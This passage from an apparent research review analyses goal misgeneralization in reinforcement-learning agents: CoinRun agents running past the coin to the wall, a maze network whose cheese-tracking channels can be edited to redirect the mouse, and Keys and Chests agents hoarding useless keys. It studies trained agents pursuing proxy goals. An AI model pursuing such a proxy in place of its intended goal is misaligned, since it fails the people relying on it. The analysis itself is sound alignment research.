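and a coin that added 2 points could pass for one that added none. These figures are invented, but they show that "no discernible difference" has to be read together with the error bars. Painting the coin out of each image and comparing the two estimates would give a much smaller margin, because everything else in the picture stays the same. The paper does not say whether its images formed such pairs.

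The test addresses two of Hilton's objections. The agents trained on Procgen levels, so they were used to observations without velocity squares. The test also involved no selection of features, so a weak coin feature could not be left out. But because it measures only the final output, the test cannot show whether the coin features are less active or only less influential. It also cannot show that the network doesn't use the coin internally, since one feature could add 1 point for a coin while another subtracts 1, leaving the output unchanged.

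It also leaves the 2020 network untested. That network had a simpler design and trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many, so its critic may have learned something different. Its estimate rose briefly when it mistook a background shape for a coin, which suggests that it responds to coin-like shapes. But the shape was next to a wall, so the network may respond to coins only when they are beside a wall. Running the 950-image comparison on the published network, with levels from the original game, would settle the question and take a modest amount of work.

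### What the gradient maps add

The end wall is the most obvious feature that could raise the value estimate at the end of a level, but the final screens may also differ in other ways, such as having no more platforms to the right. To narrow this down, Langosco and colleagues mapped how much the critic's output would change with each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

They interpret the maps cautiously. Buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so they disregard the sign and look only at the strength. They also say that the coin could still matter somewhat. There are good reasons for this caution:

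- The maps use plain gradients and not integrated ones, so a coin that the network has clearly recognized may leave no trace.
- The researchers averaged the gradients over the three colour channels, which can hide a response to colour. Suppose the estimate rises by 1 for each unit of red or green in a pixel and falls by 2 for each unit of blue. The average is 0, but turning the pixel from white to yellow raises the estimate.
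- They divided each map by its own largest value, so one cannot compare the strength of a coin in one frame with that of a wall in another.

The maps make it more likely that the wall is responsible, but pasting the end wall into frames from the middle of a level would test this directly. If the estimate jumped, the wall alone would be enough to raise it.

### A wall the agent can walk through

In training, running right takes the agent to the end wall, so running right and running to the wall look the same. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the character can pass through the end wall. They reasoned that an agent whose behaviour matched its critic's value estimates should stop at the wall, or return to it after passing through.

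The agent did neither. It reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time without stopping. If it had a 2.6% chance of stopping at each encounter, it would pass through all 114 times only about one time in 20, so the true chance is probably lower.

The paper also plots the critic's value estimate over a typical episode. The estimate peaks at around step 35, when the character is just left of the wall, about where the coin would normally be, and falls as the character moves on. The researchers conclude that the critic has learned the proxy "move to the wall" and the actor has learned "move right". They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learned from a critic that had itself learned a proxy.

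This goes further than the 2021 post, which said only that both parts seemed to favour the end of the level over the coin. The paper also concludes, more generally, that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

### Whether actor and critic learned different goals

In one sense, the disagreement is real. Suppose the estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.70 over the step through the wall (the numbers are made up). With no reward, PPO's basic measure of how things turned out is

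$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 0.70 - 0.95 \approx -0.25$$

The actor moves right at the wall even though its own critic's value estimates imply that this is a mistake. If training continued on these levels, PPO would strongly penalize that action.

It is less clear that this shows two different goals. In every training level, the episode ended when the character touched the coin beside the end wall, so the agent never had to decide what to do next. Its last successful action was usually to keep moving right. An agent that had learned to run to the wall, or even to the coin, would have had no practice in stopping there. It would never have needed to turn back either, because the wall was always ahead. We would therefore expect an actor that pursues "move right" to pass through the wall, but we would expect the same of one that has reached its target and repeats its last action.

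The argument from the critic has a similar weakness. A high value estimate in front of the wall predicts that reward is about to arrive, which is correct on ordinary levels. The drop in the estimate beyond the wall may show that the critic "prefers" the wall, or only that its training included nothing like the view there.

The paper attributes the difference to different inductive biases, meaning that the two parts tend to pick up different patterns from the same data. A simpler explanation is that they have different tasks. The actor can succeed with nearly the same action throughout a level, running or jumping to the right, wherever the level ends. The critic has to estimate how far away the reward is. For an agent that never fails, the value is about 0.78 of the coin's reward at 250 steps from the coin and 0.98 at 20 steps. Ignoring the wall would therefore put the critic's estimate off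 by about 0.2 near the end of a typical level, but it would not make the actor play worse. The actor can probably detect the wall too, since both parts sit on top of the same convolutional layers, but it has little use for that information.

Under this explanation, neither part needs the coin. When the coin is in view during training, the wall usually is too, and the wall is larger and easier to detect.

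An experiment could test the actor's goal before the actor reaches anything unfamiliar, for example with a level that forks into an upper path that soon ends at a tall wall, like the one at the end of a level, and a lower path that continues to the right. The actor should take the upper path more often if it runs to walls, but not if it just runs right. Another experiment could train an agent with deep Q-learning, which has no separate actor whose actions could conflict with the value estimates. If those estimates peaked at the wall, the agent should stay there.

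The experiment shows that a map of the value estimate is a poor guide to behaviour. Someone who saw only the critic's output would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and that prediction would have been wrong in all 114 cases.

### Whether later work examined the critic

Moving the coin in 2% of training levels mostly corrects the agents' behaviour, but the paper does not report the 950-image comparison for agents trained this way. The change may also have corrected the critic. However, a critic that relies mainly on the wall would still be right most of the time, because the coin is still at the wall in 98% of levels.

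Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what happens when such levels are rarer still. They measure an agent's regret on a level $\theta$, which is how much less its policy $\pi$ earns than the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here $V$ is the true expected reward on that level and not a network's estimate of it.

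Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over all levels. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy and the true goal differ in a share $\alpha$ of the levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly then averages at most $\alpha$ less reward than the best possible agent. Real training stops somewhat short of the optimum, so it may well produce such an agent when $\alpha$ is small. Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest. For an agent that follows the proxy, these are the levels where the proxy fails, so it trains on more and more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on the new levels.

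They tested this in three simple grid worlds modelled on the environments in the 2022 paper. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced agents that ran to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all avoided this at 1%. The most advanced one, given exact regret values, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. With regret estimated from experience, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world.

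These agents also trained with PPO, so they had critics, but the main text contains no analysis of the critics. The scores measure only the reward the agents collected on levels where the proxy fails. The adversary did not use the critics either, since it estimated regret from actual rewards.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might use a value network's predictions to improve the regret estimates. The CoinRun result is a reason to be careful with this. On a level with a moved coin, a critic that gives a high value to an empty end wall would overestimate the agent's return. The estimated regret would then be too low, and the adversary might drop the levels needed for training.

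In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask how an agent's goals depend on the order of its training. They trained 298 agents with PPO to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Many agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

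They summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a score, as in chess ratings. The probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. A difference of 1 corresponds to choosing $A$ about 73% of the time. For pairs that they had left out when fitting the scores, these predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of cases, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and objects from the first stage often stayed attractive after the second. Brown and Young also built a model with 57 fitted settings that predicts an agent's choices from its training history.

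The scores they call the agent's "values" describe only which object the agent goes to and are unrelated to a critic's value estimates, which the main text does not examine. The same agents would be well suited to studying those estimates. One could place each object at the same distance from the agent, record the critic's estimate, and compare the ranking with the scores. With almost 300 agents, this would show whether critics usually give higher estimates for the objects that agents go to, a question for which the CoinRun work has only one example.

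## Finding and changing the goal features of a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on Procgen's Maze game, with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often ran to the corner anyway. Another team later analyzed one of these networks and found channels that track the cheese's position. By changing activations while the network ran, they could make the mouse ignore the cheese or head for a spot they chose. They judged every edit by the mouse's actions, and the effect on the value estimate remains unknown.

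### The network and its mazes

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, much larger than the simplified CoinRun network of 2020. The network has no memory, but each image shows the whole maze, so it can find its way without any. It controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares.

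Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, numbered by the size of the region where the cheese could appear. For network 1, the cheese was always in the top-right square. For network 2, it could be anywhere in the top-right 2 by 2 block, and so on. Mini and colleagues mostly studied network 5.

The smaller the region, the better the corner works as a proxy for the cheese. In network 1's training mazes, a mouse that runs to the top-right square always gets the cheese. In network 5's, the mouse also has to find the cheese once it gets near the corner, so detecting the cheese helps. Networks 1 and 2 did not go after cheese outside the top-right area, but network 5 often did.

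### Predicting the choice between cheese and corner

In many mazes, the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner start out together and then split at what the team calls the decision square. The team let the mouse run once in each of 10,000 sampled mazes, then discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is also the accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

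To do better, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of maze measurements into a probability. They tried 11 measurements, and six of them beat the 71.4% baseline individually. But these six overlap heavily. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, for instance, is almost the same as its distance to the 5 by 5 corner region. With such overlap, a regression can give a measurement the wrong sign and make up for it elsewhere, much as a network can give the end wall in CoinRun a negative weight. They therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the three measurements whose sign never changed:

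| Measurement | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 |

Together with an intercept of 1.355, these predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. This removes a little over a third of the baseline's errors. The coefficients only make sense if the distances are in standard deviations and not in squares. On that reading, a maze with average distances gives a probability of

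$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.355}} \approx 0.79$$

that the mouse gets the cheese. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, the exponent becomes $1.355 - 1.405 = -0.05$ and the probability drops to about 0.49. The team warns against reading much into the exact sizes, and regards the stable signs as the better evidence.

The number of steps to the cheese should matter to any agent trained with discounting, but once that number is known, the straight-line distance should not matter, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude from the effect of straight-line distance that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this effect is the weakest of the three. Removing straight-line distance from the regression only lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. When they repeated the regression on networks 3 to 15, the coefficient for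 straight-line distance was negative for nine networks, zero for three and positive for one, while the other two coefficients were negative every time. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, rated the evidence for this effect as weak in a later post, and the evidence for the other two as strong.

The team interprets the regression as a sign that the network has several goals, whose influence varies from maze to maze. The regression does show that the choice is not random. But a network with a single goal might produce a similar pattern if it detected cheese less reliably far from the corner, where cheese never appeared in training, because the mouse would then miss it more often there. Two goals also don't explain everything the mouse does, since in some mazes it stops well short of both the cheese and the corner.

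### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers looked for a representation of the cheese in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. In channel 55, positive activations appear where the cheese is and move when it moves. The researchers looked through all 128 channels and found 11 that behave like this.

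Visual inspection can mislead in the same way as a feature's strongest examples, because a channel may follow the cheese and carry other information as well. They tested this with activation resampling:

1. Take a maze A, and a second maze B with different walls.
2. Run the network on B and record the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on A, but replace those 11 channels with the recorded values.
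4. Check whether the most probable action at A's decision square has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in A and B. When the positions differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in B.

Across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The large gap supports the team's hypothesis, but 11% is too high for channels that carry only the cheese's location, and the researchers accept that the channels also have some other, weaker influence. The 40% is harder to judge because even perfect cheese channels would not give 100%. The new position often lies in the same direction as the old one, or so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore cheese there.

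In a second version of the test, the researchers measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all open squares of 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with 11 other channels picked at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

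For the random channels, the position of the cheese makes no clear difference, as expected. For the cheese-tracking channels, the effect is 1.26 points when the cheese moves and 0.88 when it stays in the same place. The team calls this result somewhat weaker than the hypothesis predicts. They suspect that they picked channels with an unusually strong effect on the actions, which would inflate both figures. The average also gives too little weight to the most important changes, because a large change at one junction counts as much as many tiny changes along a corridor.

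### Leading the mouse with one activation

If these channels guide the mouse to the cheese, a false signal in them should lead it somewhere else. The simplest edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position that corresponds to the target. The layer's other 32,767 activations are left unchanged, and the rest of the network runs normally. The mouse then often goes to the target and ignores the real cheese. The edited value is much larger than normal, since channel 55 is usually at about 0.6 near real cheese. The team tuned the strength by hand on one maze.

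To measure success, they used the normalized path probability. For a target $t$ steps away, it is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of the shortest path. It is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so long paths do not score lower just for being long. Suppose a path has four steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.29, and its fourth root is about 0.73.

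The team removed the cheese and tried to steer the mouse to each open square of 13 by 13 mazes in turn. The average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. For a 20-step path, a score of 0.647 means a chance of about 1 in 6,000 that the mouse walks straight to the square without a wrong move or a pause, and 0.695 means about 1 in 1,400, so editing all 11 channels makes this about four times as likely. The mouse can also reach the square after detours, which the score leaves out, so the score is not a success rate.

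Targets far from the path between the start and the top-right corner are harder to reach, but the edit still raises the chance of reaching them at every distance the team measured. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, guessed in an online discussion that the edit would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right, but he had not calculated these rates.

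Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels cannot be the only route by which cheese affects the mouse. Part of the gap might also arise because the edit creates a single spike, while real cheese produces a patch of moderate activations. Copying the whole patch from a maze with cheese at the target would show how much this matters. The resampling test does copy whole channels, but the team scored it differently.

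It is disputable whether this counts as editing a goal. One reader objected that channel 55 may only encode the network's estimate of where the cheese is, so moving the activation gives the mouse a false belief without changing its goal. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he means whatever part of the computation pulls the mouse towards a location that normally matches the cheese's, which includes the channel. The retargeting results are consistent with both descriptions, since under either one the mouse should go to the edited spot. The objection matters more for broader claims about control, because an edit that moves the apparent cheese cannot make the mouse want something other than cheese.

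### A vector for cheese and a vector for the corner

The team also built edits by subtracting one set of activations from another. For the cheese vector, they ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with cheese and once without:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{maze without cheese})$$

Here $A$ is all 32,768 activations of the layer. They then subtracted this fixed vector at every step as the mouse moved through that maze.

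When the mouse is at the start square, subtracting the vector from $A(\text{maze with cheese})$ gives exactly $A(\text{maze without cheese})$, by definition. Later layers receive no other input, so the network's outputs are the same as they would be without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations around it change and the equality becomes approximate, so it was worth testing whether the edit would still work.

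In 100 mazes, the edit reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead, so damage to the network alone does not explain the result. In some mazes the edited mouse behaved just like one in a maze without cheese, but in a few its behaviour was visibly different. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place, regardless of the walls. The vector seems to hide cheese at one location rather than reduce the mouse's interest in cheese generally.

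Adding the vector had almost no effect. Grietzer's idea that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at that spot would explain this, because more evidence of cheese changes little if the network has already detected it.

*Maze-solving agents* introduced a second vector, for the top-right corner. Turner's team changed the maze so that a path led farther up into the corner, ran the network on both mazes, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the changed one. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

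Both asymmetries may have the same cause. The original maze contains the cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector moves the activations towards those of a possible maze without cheese. The original maze lacks the extra path, so adding the corner vector moves the activations towards those of a maze that has it. The opposite edits double the cheese or remove a path that was never there, and no real maze corresponds to either. If this is right, a steering vector of this kind mostly makes the network respond as it would to an image of a different maze. The team could have tested this by checking whether the mouse behaves the same way with the corner vector added as it does in the changed maze, as they did for the cheese.

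The paper defines the corner vector inconsistently. The main text subtracts the two sets of activations in the opposite order from the appendix, and only the appendix's order fits the explanation that a path into the corner attracts the mouse. The formula in the main text also has cheese in only one of the two mazes. If the experiments used mazes that differed in this way, part of the corner vector's effect may come from hiding the cheese. It would then be less surprising that adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time worked without interference.

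### Channel 121 and the move upwards

These edits change what the mouse does but don't locate the cause of its mistakes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a student project on the same network, looked for that cause in the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected layers. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, placed so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 reacted most to this change. The sum of its activations was high when the path to the cheese led up and low otherwise.

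The project then collected 25 by 25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square and a sum above 30. In training-like mazes, a sum that high almost guarantees that the way to the cheese is up. With the cheese in the usual corner region, the way to the cheese was up in 99.5% of 1,000 mazes, and the most probable move was up in 99.7%. With the cheese elsewhere, the way to the cheese was up in only 39.1% of 1,000 mazes, but the most probable move was still up in 95.1%. In the 60.9% of mazes where up did not lead to the cheese, it led to the corner. A second channel, number 73, showed the same pattern for moves to the right.

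The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the decision squares in the training-like mazes are closer to the cheese on average, and the project did not control for that. Still, it suggests that the final layers turn a high activation into a move up in both kinds of maze, but that the link between the activation and the cheese fails in the new mazes.

To check that the channel causes the move, the project set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. There the mouse rarely needs to go up. The share of mazes in which it found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%:

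| | Original found cheese | Original did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited found cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 98%, and the post doesn't explain why. Results improved on about 157 mazes and got worse on 35, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse up. It is weaker evidence about misgeneralization, because weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. An ordinary "up" channel that always pointed along the mouse's chosen route would pass the same test. A useful control would be to zero channel 121 in mazes with the cheese at the top left, where an upward push should often help. The information is also spread over many channels. The edit left more than 40% of the mazes unsolved, and when the project zeroed 16 important channels in one maze, the mouse's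 behaviour changed a lot but it would still have gone to the cheese.

The post treats the result as a first step and leaves open why channel 121 activates on the way to the corner. It offers a self-described wild guess that the mouse first learned to run to the corner and later learned to go to the cheese, and that training stopped before the first habit disappeared. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training could test this. If the guess is right, the channel should follow the corner early in training and gradually shift to following the cheese.

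Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same bias with different tools, saliency maps and feature maps, and report that their maze agent moved to the top-right corner even in mazes without a goal. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* used empty mazes to study whether cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* studied Heist, which has several objects to collect.

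### How the edits compare with the 2020 weight edit

The CoinRun researchers had also removed a feature from a network, by projecting it out of the weights. Their article, *Understanding RL Vision*, and the maze study differ in almost every detail of how they did it:

| | Buzzsaw edit, 2020 | One activation, 2023 | Cheese vector, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights of one layer, for good | One activation at each step | Many activations at each step |
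| Where it applies | Everywhere in the image | At a chosen target | Where the cheese is in that maze |
| Score | Deaths over 10,000 levels | Probability of each move on the path to the target | Probability of the move towards the cheese |
| Completeness | About 39% of the effect of invisible buzzsaws | Weaker than real cheese at the target | Often the same as removing the cheese, with exceptions |

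The cheese vector handles an easier task than the buzzsaw edit, though it looks more complete. The maze image does not scroll, so the cheese stays in one place for the whole episode, and the team computes a new vector for each maze using an image of that maze without the cheese. In CoinRun, the view moves with the character, so buzzsaws move across the image and a vector tied to one position would soon be in the wrong place. The 2020 edit works wherever the buzzsaw appears, in levels the researchers had never seen.

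During the project, Turner initially gave a 70% chance that adding and subtracting activations would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. He lowered it to 40% in early March 2023 because he realized that buzzsaws move in the visual field, then raised it to 60% five days later after further results. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would build a buzzsaw vector for the CoinRun network and count how often the agent dies.

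In the maze experiment most similar to the 2020 edit, Grietzer set channel 55 to zero everywhere, in dozens of mazes. The team mentions this experiment only briefly. The mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese, with no other obvious change. This resembles the partial blindness that the buzzsaw edit caused, probably for the same reason, since other channels still carry information about the cheese.

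The scores also measure different things. The number of deaths depends on what happens over a whole level, including luck and recovery along the way. The probability at the decision square measures only the choice the team cares about and is much less noisy, but an edit could shift that choice and still leave the mouse stuck a few squares later. The channel 121 project is closer to the 2020 study in this respect because it counted how often the mouse found the cheese in complete runs.

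### The missing value readings

The maze network has a critic, as PPO requires, and its value output depends on the same layers that the team edited. But the team scored the resampling, the retargeting and the vectors by the network's actions. No one appears to have published measurements of the value estimate under any of these edits.

Before releasing their results, the team invited readers to make forecasts. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout asked how often the mouse's most probable action also leads to the critic's highest value estimate, at decision squares, in whole test mazes and in training mazes. (TurnTrout is Turner's username, and shard theory is his view that trained agents consist of several influences on their decisions, each active in different situations.) The question is the maze version of the CoinRun wall experiment, in which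 the critic's estimate peaked at the wall and the actor ran on. The team later listed the agreement between actor and critic among the results they hoped to release, but the four posts collected in TurnTrout (2023), *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, are about the forecasts, the edits, the corner vector and the behavioural statistics.

The measurement would be easy to make, and the maze suits it better than CoinRun does. With the usual discount factor of 0.999, cheese that the mouse is sure to reach in 30 steps is worth $10 \times 0.999^{30}$, or about 9.7 points. Without cheese the true value is 0, because nothing else gives a reward. Removing the cheese therefore lowers the true value by nearly the whole reward, whereas a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level may hardly change the true value for an agent that runs past it.

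Subtracting the cheese vector at the start square is the same as deleting the cheese from the picture, so no edit is needed there. One could compare the critic's value estimates with and without the cheese in a few hundred mazes. Deleting the cheese should sharply lower the estimate if it depends on the cheese, but barely change it if it depends on the corner, as the CoinRun critic's estimate seemed to depend on the end of the level. However, mazes without cheese never occurred in training, so a fall might partly reflect an unfamiliar picture. Moving the cheese to a dead end that the mouse ignores would avoid that problem, because the picture would still contain cheese and the true value would still be close to 0.

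The edits would then show whether the critic uses the same channels as the actor. A fair test would be to resample the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere and record the value output along with the actions, because the resampled activations come from real mazes. The +5.5 edit is less suitable because it is about nine times the normal activation, and a value output trained only on ordinary mazes could respond to it unpredictably.

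## Agents with several targets: keys, chests and gems

In CoinRun and Maze, the only object worth reaching is the one that gives the reward. In games with keys, the agent gets no reward for picking up a key but needs it to get the reward later. If a network's value estimate rises near a key, the critic may be predicting the reward that the key makes possible, or it may have learned to value keys whether or not they open anything. Researchers have trained agents on two such games, and in both, the agents went after keys they had no use for. Nobody seems to have published value estimates for either agent, so it remains unknown whether their critics also overvalue unneeded keys.

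### What a key is worth

In Heist, the agent must open the locks in a fixed order. *EnvGen* (2024), a paper about training agents on levels generated by language models, notes that the game gives a score only for stealing the gem. A key's effect on the true value therefore depends on what else is in the level.

Suppose the gem is worth 10 points and a reliable agent needs 150 steps to fetch the keys, open the locks and reach it. With the usual discount factor of 0.999, the value at the start of the level is $10 \times 0.999^{150}$, or about 8.6 points. If somebody deletes one key and leaves its lock, the value falls to 0 because the agent can no longer win. If they also delete the lock, the gem may be only 60 steps away, which would raise the value to about 9.4.

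On ordinary levels, the agent collects keys on its way to the gem, so a maze with few keys left tends to have a high value. A critic could therefore give visible keys a negative contribution, because they show that the agent has more left to do, even though it needs every key. An accurate value estimate should also hardly change when a reliable agent picks up a key, since the estimate already included the expected pickup.

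### Agents that collect keys they cannot use

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. Any key opens any chest. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Each opened chest gives a reward, and nothing else does. If a chest pays $r$, the most the agent can still earn, ignoring discounting, is

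$$r \times \min(K, C)$$

where $K$ is the number of keys, in the maze or in the agent's possession, and $C$ is the number of unopened chests.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so each key was worth one chest, and a critic could predict the reward from the number of keys $K$ alone. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were worthless.

On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner, while chests remained unopened. The researchers describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They say it "routinely" put keys first but, unlike in their CoinRun wall experiment, give no counts.

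The agent's average reward was much lower on the test levels than in training. More of this loss probably comes from episodes in which the agent got stuck or ran out of time than from detours for extra keys. Detours alone can explain little of it, because a 20-step detour reduces the discounted reward by only 2% and does not reduce the number of opened chests unless the agent runs out of time. The test levels may also have offered less reward, since the paper does not report how many chests they contained.

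### Why the agents prefer keys

Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys are a denser proxy, meaning that the agent comes across keys more often than it earns a reward. The agent gets no reward for picking up a key, so a denser proxy could help PPO only through the critic.

Suppose that early in training the agent has a 30% chance of picking up a nearby key, and an 80% chance of opening a chest once it has one. Ignoring discounting and other keys, the true value is 0.24 of a chest's reward before the pickup and 0.80 after it. If the critic has learned these values, the temporal-difference error that PPO uses to estimate advantages is about $+0.56$ at the pickup, and PPO makes the moves that led to the key more likely. The agent therefore learns to fetch keys before it has learned to open chests reliably.

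However, keys are not much more common than rewards in the training levels. Each key opens one chest, so an agent that plays well collects about as many keys as rewards. A simpler explanation is that no training level had more keys than chests. Fetching every key was therefore always right, and training never penalized an agent for failing to compare the two numbers.

Adam Shimi, commenting on the earlier post by jbkjr and Langosco, described the behaviour differently, as collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. He asked whether the agent does open all the chests when it doesn't get stuck at the inventory, which the published results don't show. If it does, its mistake is mostly a waste of time, and one could hardly say that it wants keys instead of chests.

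A plausible reason the agent visits the inventory is that its network is convolutional. A filter that detects keys in the maze will probably also respond to the pictures of keys in the inventory. In training, the agent could usually use a key soon after finding it, but on the test levels it ends up with several keys in the inventory, and these may be the only keys left on the screen.

A high value estimate for keys in the inventory would be correct on training levels, because a key the agent already holds is closer to a reward than one it still has to fetch. The error is in the actor, which walks towards the inventory keys. A value map that highlighted the inventory could therefore seem to explain the agent's behaviour even if the critic was working correctly.

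All the critic tests in the 2022 paper, including the comparison of images with and without a coin, use CoinRun. For Keys and Chests, the appendix contains only a curve of the agent's average reward during training.

### A Heist network that shares its channels

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied the internals of a network trained on ordinary Heist levels. The network has five convolutional layers, following the reduced design in *Understanding RL Vision*. It was trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, because it did not learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred levels. After training, it earned an average of 9.99 out of 10 points. The levels contain up to three keys, which the agent always needs in the order blue, green, red.

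To see how the network represents these objects, the student placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At each step, the student ran the network on four versions of the frame, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end of that arm.

The same channels responded to each key and to the gem, with a different average activation for each of the four objects. During the walk, these averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. One might have expected a separate group of channels for each object, since Mini and colleagues had found 11 channels that follow the cheese in Maze.

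The correlations are weaker evidence of sharing than they look. The four frames are identical apart from one small object, so the agent's movement alone could make the averages rise and fall together. The differences in level between the averages are more informative, but they could reflect either which object is present or how far the game has progressed. In normal play, a maze with a green key and no blue one means that the agent has already used the blue key.

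The student also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact off a layer's activations. One set of probes predicted the agent's current target and another the direction it should move in:

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |

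The thesis concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a movement. The high scores support this, but the low ones should be interpreted cautiously. Some single channels in layer 1a identified an object with over 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. A probe with access to the whole layer could have used those channels, so unless the two tests measured different things, its 20% score reflects a failure of the probe rather than missing information.

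The shared channels might also be mixtures of separate features. To check this, the student used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Five autoencoders for each of layers 3a and 4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels, again gave features that responded to several objects. This counts somewhat against hidden key detectors. But the autoencoders reproduced almost all the variation in the activations, which suggests that the sparsity constraint was too weak to do much to separate mixed features.

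### A map of places still to visit

The clearest pattern, which the thesis calls spatial gating, appeared when the student followed the activations over entire episodes. In channel 18 of layer 4a, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an item, the activations around that item rise to nearly zero. In one episode, the channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the items.

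The student had been looking for the cause of an earlier result. In a maze with four arms, each containing a key or the gem, and no locks, it was possible to redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer:

| Layer | Amount added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key 93% of the time |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key 75% |
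| 2a | +0.40 | Gem 12.2% |
| 1a | Best amount found | Gem 50% |

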